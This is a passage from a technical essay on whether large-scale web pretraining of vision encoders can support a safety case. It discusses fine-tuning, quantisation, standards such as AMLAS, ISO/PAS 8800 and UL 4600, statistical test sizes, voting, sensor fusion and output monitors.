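Fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness that came from pretraining. Fitting even a linear probe on ImageNet labels removed nearly all of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness, and that left the encoder itself unchanged. In 2021, researchers proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights of the original model with those of the fine-tuned one:

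$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between often give a model that does well on the new task and is more accurate on unfamiliar pictures than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

For a safety case, though, the mixture is a new model that needs its own tests, because test results for two networks don't carry over to their average. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another always outputs 0 if the weights are 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. With the average of these weights, 1 and 1, it returns its input unchanged.

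Fine-tuning can also add robustness, but mainly to the distortions it targets. When Gao and colleagues trained on blur, for example, they gained little robustness to noise. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models which found that fine-tuning can weaken their useful tendency to rely on shape. A developer therefore has to measure how fine-tuning changes robustness to each distortion that matters.

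Compression often means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, and the memory that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs from about 16 gigabytes to 4.5. Erol blurred 100 pictures moderately and compared the accuracy of four models before and after.

| Model | Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Blurred accuracy |
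|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |

The 4-bit version of the 7B model lost 3 points and the 16-bit version lost none. Erol takes this as a tentative sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the comparison is weak evidence for that.

 

Erol chose pictures that SmolVLM2 and the 4-bit model both got right, so blur could not raise their scores. The 16-bit version started with three errors that blur might have corrected. The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the 7B model scored the same on the blurred pictures.

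The results on clean pictures are more informative. On at least three of the 100, the 4-bit version was right and the 16-bit version wrong, so quantisation changed some answers even without blur. Test results for the full model therefore do not show which pictures the compressed one will get right. Earlier work that Erol summarises also found that quantising CLIP always affected its reliability, and that the effect depended on the pretraining data and the quantisation method. Distillation, another way to get a smaller model, can reduce accuracy much more, as the ObjectNet score of DINOv3's smallest student showed.

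Lee and colleagues note that the owner of a system often depends on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration that passed the tests. After an update, a similar overall score is not enough to show that the old evidence still applies, because the old and new versions may be wrong on different images.

### What official guidance asks for

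AMLAS requires developers to write down what their data must contain, and the data must be relevant to the intended setting, complete, accurate and balanced. Anyone who reuses an existing dataset should explain why it suits the new setting. A separate set of verification images stays hidden from the team that builds the model. People who are sufficiently independent of that team must verify each safety requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof.

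A pretrained encoder fits this process only partly. Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, such as image classifiers, and not for generative models. A developer who trains a classifier on top of DINOv3 can follow the process for the labelled images and the verification set, but would need records that only Meta has to follow it for the pretraining images.

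The main text on AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It has sections on analysing, verifying and maintaining datasets, on virtual and physical testing, and on reapproving a model after retraining. An annex in the August 2024 draft covers transfer learning, distillation and changes to a model. According to ISO, the document focuses on machine learning in general, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

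ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the field too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore gives principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project. The argument from scale fits this approach poorly, because the number of pretraining images is the same for every project that uses the encoder. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the sources from which developers should derive AI safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 include a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation.

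UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out the topics that a safety case must address. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists testing, data integrity, software tool qualification and lifecycle concerns among them. The scope published by GlobalSpec also includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, and it names machine-learning training data. A developer who cites a billion web images would therefore also have to consider what is missing from them.

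Some of the evidence has to come from the encoder's maker and some from the company that builds the system. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) calls these upstream and downstream assurance, and argues that safety engineers will have to deal with model providers in a new way. The paper is about language models in vehicles, and it finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. The problem of who can supply the evidence also arises with a web-trained encoder. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also concludes that safety-critical machine learning needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

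### A requirement of 1 in 1,000

Suppose a system can tolerate a changed label on at most 1 in 1,000 one-pixel shifts. This limit is invented, and a real one can be hard to set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that no such targets exist for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to a person in others.

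DINOv2's measured consistency is 97.6%, so its label changes in 24 of every 1,000 shifts, which is 24 times the limit. Choosing crops that move with the scene raises consistency to 99.5%, but the label still changes in about 5 of every 1,000 shifts.

Now suppose that a better model keeps its label on all of 1,000 independent images, each with one random shift. If its true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips on $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

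$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 images this gives 0.3%, so even a perfect result can't rule out a flip rate three times the limit. The developer would need 2,995 images without a flip, or about 4,740 with one flip. Even a model that flips on only 1 in 2,000 shifts, half the limit, would get through 2,995 images without a flip 22% of the time.

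Testing 1,000 images under all eight one-pixel shifts gives fewer than 8,000 independent tests, because label changes cluster on certain images. If DINOv2's label changes were independent, about 18% of images would change label under at least one of the eight shifts, but the measured share was 6.55%. In the extreme case, where every fragile image changes label under all eight shifts, testing one shift would give as much information as testing all eight.

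The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample of what the system will see in use. ImageNet photographs are not a random sample of what a car's camera records, so a developer would need thousands of suitable images for each important condition. A draft ISO/IEC standard covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

Some industries set failure limits too low for any such test to confirm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives aviation's target for large aircraft as at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. The paper argues that results on held-out data can't be enough for an assurance case, so it also examines the internal features of a vision transformer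 that locates runways, separating those that represent geometry from those that reflect incidental style. Unlike the size of a training set, such an analysis at least concerns the particular model in the aircraft.

### Replies in defence of web-trained models

The best models beat the average person on LAION-C's distortions, and defenders can point out that we let people drive cars and read X-rays. To support a safety case, a comparison with people would have to use the system's own task and conditions, and give people as much time as they have in practice. It would also have to compare dangerous errors, not just total errors, since people and models failed on different images. Matching people is a demanding standard for one-pixel shifts, because a person would hardly notice the change.

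Another reply is that a system can combine several frames, so that one changed label does no harm. Suppose there are only two possible labels and the system takes a majority vote over three slightly shifted images. If each flips independently with probability $p$, the vote is changed with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

With DINOv2's 2.4% flip rate, this gives 1.7 changed votes per 1,000, and using five images gives 0.13. But DINOv2's flips are not independent. Only 6.55% of images were fragile, meaning that a shift could flip them, and 2.4% of random shifts caused a flip, so a random shift flips a fragile image about 37% of the time. The table compares the results with and without independence, assuming all fragile images are equally likely to flip.

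| Images in the vote | Changed results per 1,000, independent flips | Changed results per 1,000, clustered flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 17 |

When flips are clustered, voting over five images removes less than a third of them. Real video frames also differ in noise, lighting and viewpoint, which might make their errors more independent. A developer who relies on voting would have to measure how often several neighbouring frames are wrong together.

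The same applies to combining different sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the radar misses 20% of the obstacles that the camera misses, together they miss 1 in 500. Radar has no patch grid, so one-pixel shifts should not affect it, but heavy rain might affect both sensors.

A system can also include a monitor that checks the model's output. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides an argument template for that design. The developer then has to show that the monitor detects the relevant failures, and the model's own confidence may not be enough for this. On 2,000 questions about pictures, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% and an accuracy of 55.6%. Its confidence was above 90% on every answer, so a monitor that rejected answers below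 90% would have rejected none of them. Erol cautions that the way confidence is calculated for short answers may explain part of this result.

Finally, no component has to be perfect. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who worked on UL 4600, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of loss, not zero. This is right, and it means that 24 changed labels per 1,000 could be acceptable in some systems. To show it, a developer has to follow the errors through to harm. If a system labels $N$ images an hour, a share $p$ of the labels change, a share $h$ of those changes are dangerous, and the rest of the system catches a share $c$ of the dangerous ones, the hourly rate of uncaught dangerous changes is

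$$\lambda = N\,p\,h\,(1-c).$$

In an invented example with ten images a second (36,000 an hour), $p$ = 0.024, $h$ = 0.001 and $c$ = 0.99, $\lambda$ is about 0.0086, or one uncaught dangerous change every 116 hours. With $p$ = 0.001, it would be one every 2,800 hours. Better monitoring could achieve the same improvement, so reducing the encoder's flip rate isn't always the best option. But the developer needs evidence for all four numbers, and the size of the pretraining set doesn't provide it for any of them.

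### What credit scale can earn

A developer with time to test only a few encoders still has good reason to include some pretrained at web scale. Large-scale pretraining was associated with better results on unfamiliar photographs for DINOv3 and on scans from new hospitals for nnFoundation. Once a system has been tested, its results are far more direct evidence than the size of the training set, which then adds little.

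A record of what the training images contain would be stronger evidence than the number of images. If the model's maker could show that many were taken at night by dashboard cameras with dirty lenses, a developer would have some reason to expect the model to handle those conditions. The developer could then focus testing on conditions the record doesn't cover, but should still run a few tests on those it does.

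A developer could also try to use scale to justify a shorter test. In a simple Bayesian calculation, prior confidence in a model counts as $m$ imaginary images without a flip, so a limit of 1 flip in 1,000 images requires only $2{,}995 - m$ real ones. Halving the test would require an $m$ of about 1,500. There is no established way to convert a billion pretraining images into a value of $m$, and the measurements so far suggest a small one. At DINOv2's flip rate, a run of 1,500 independent images without a flip would be practically impossible.
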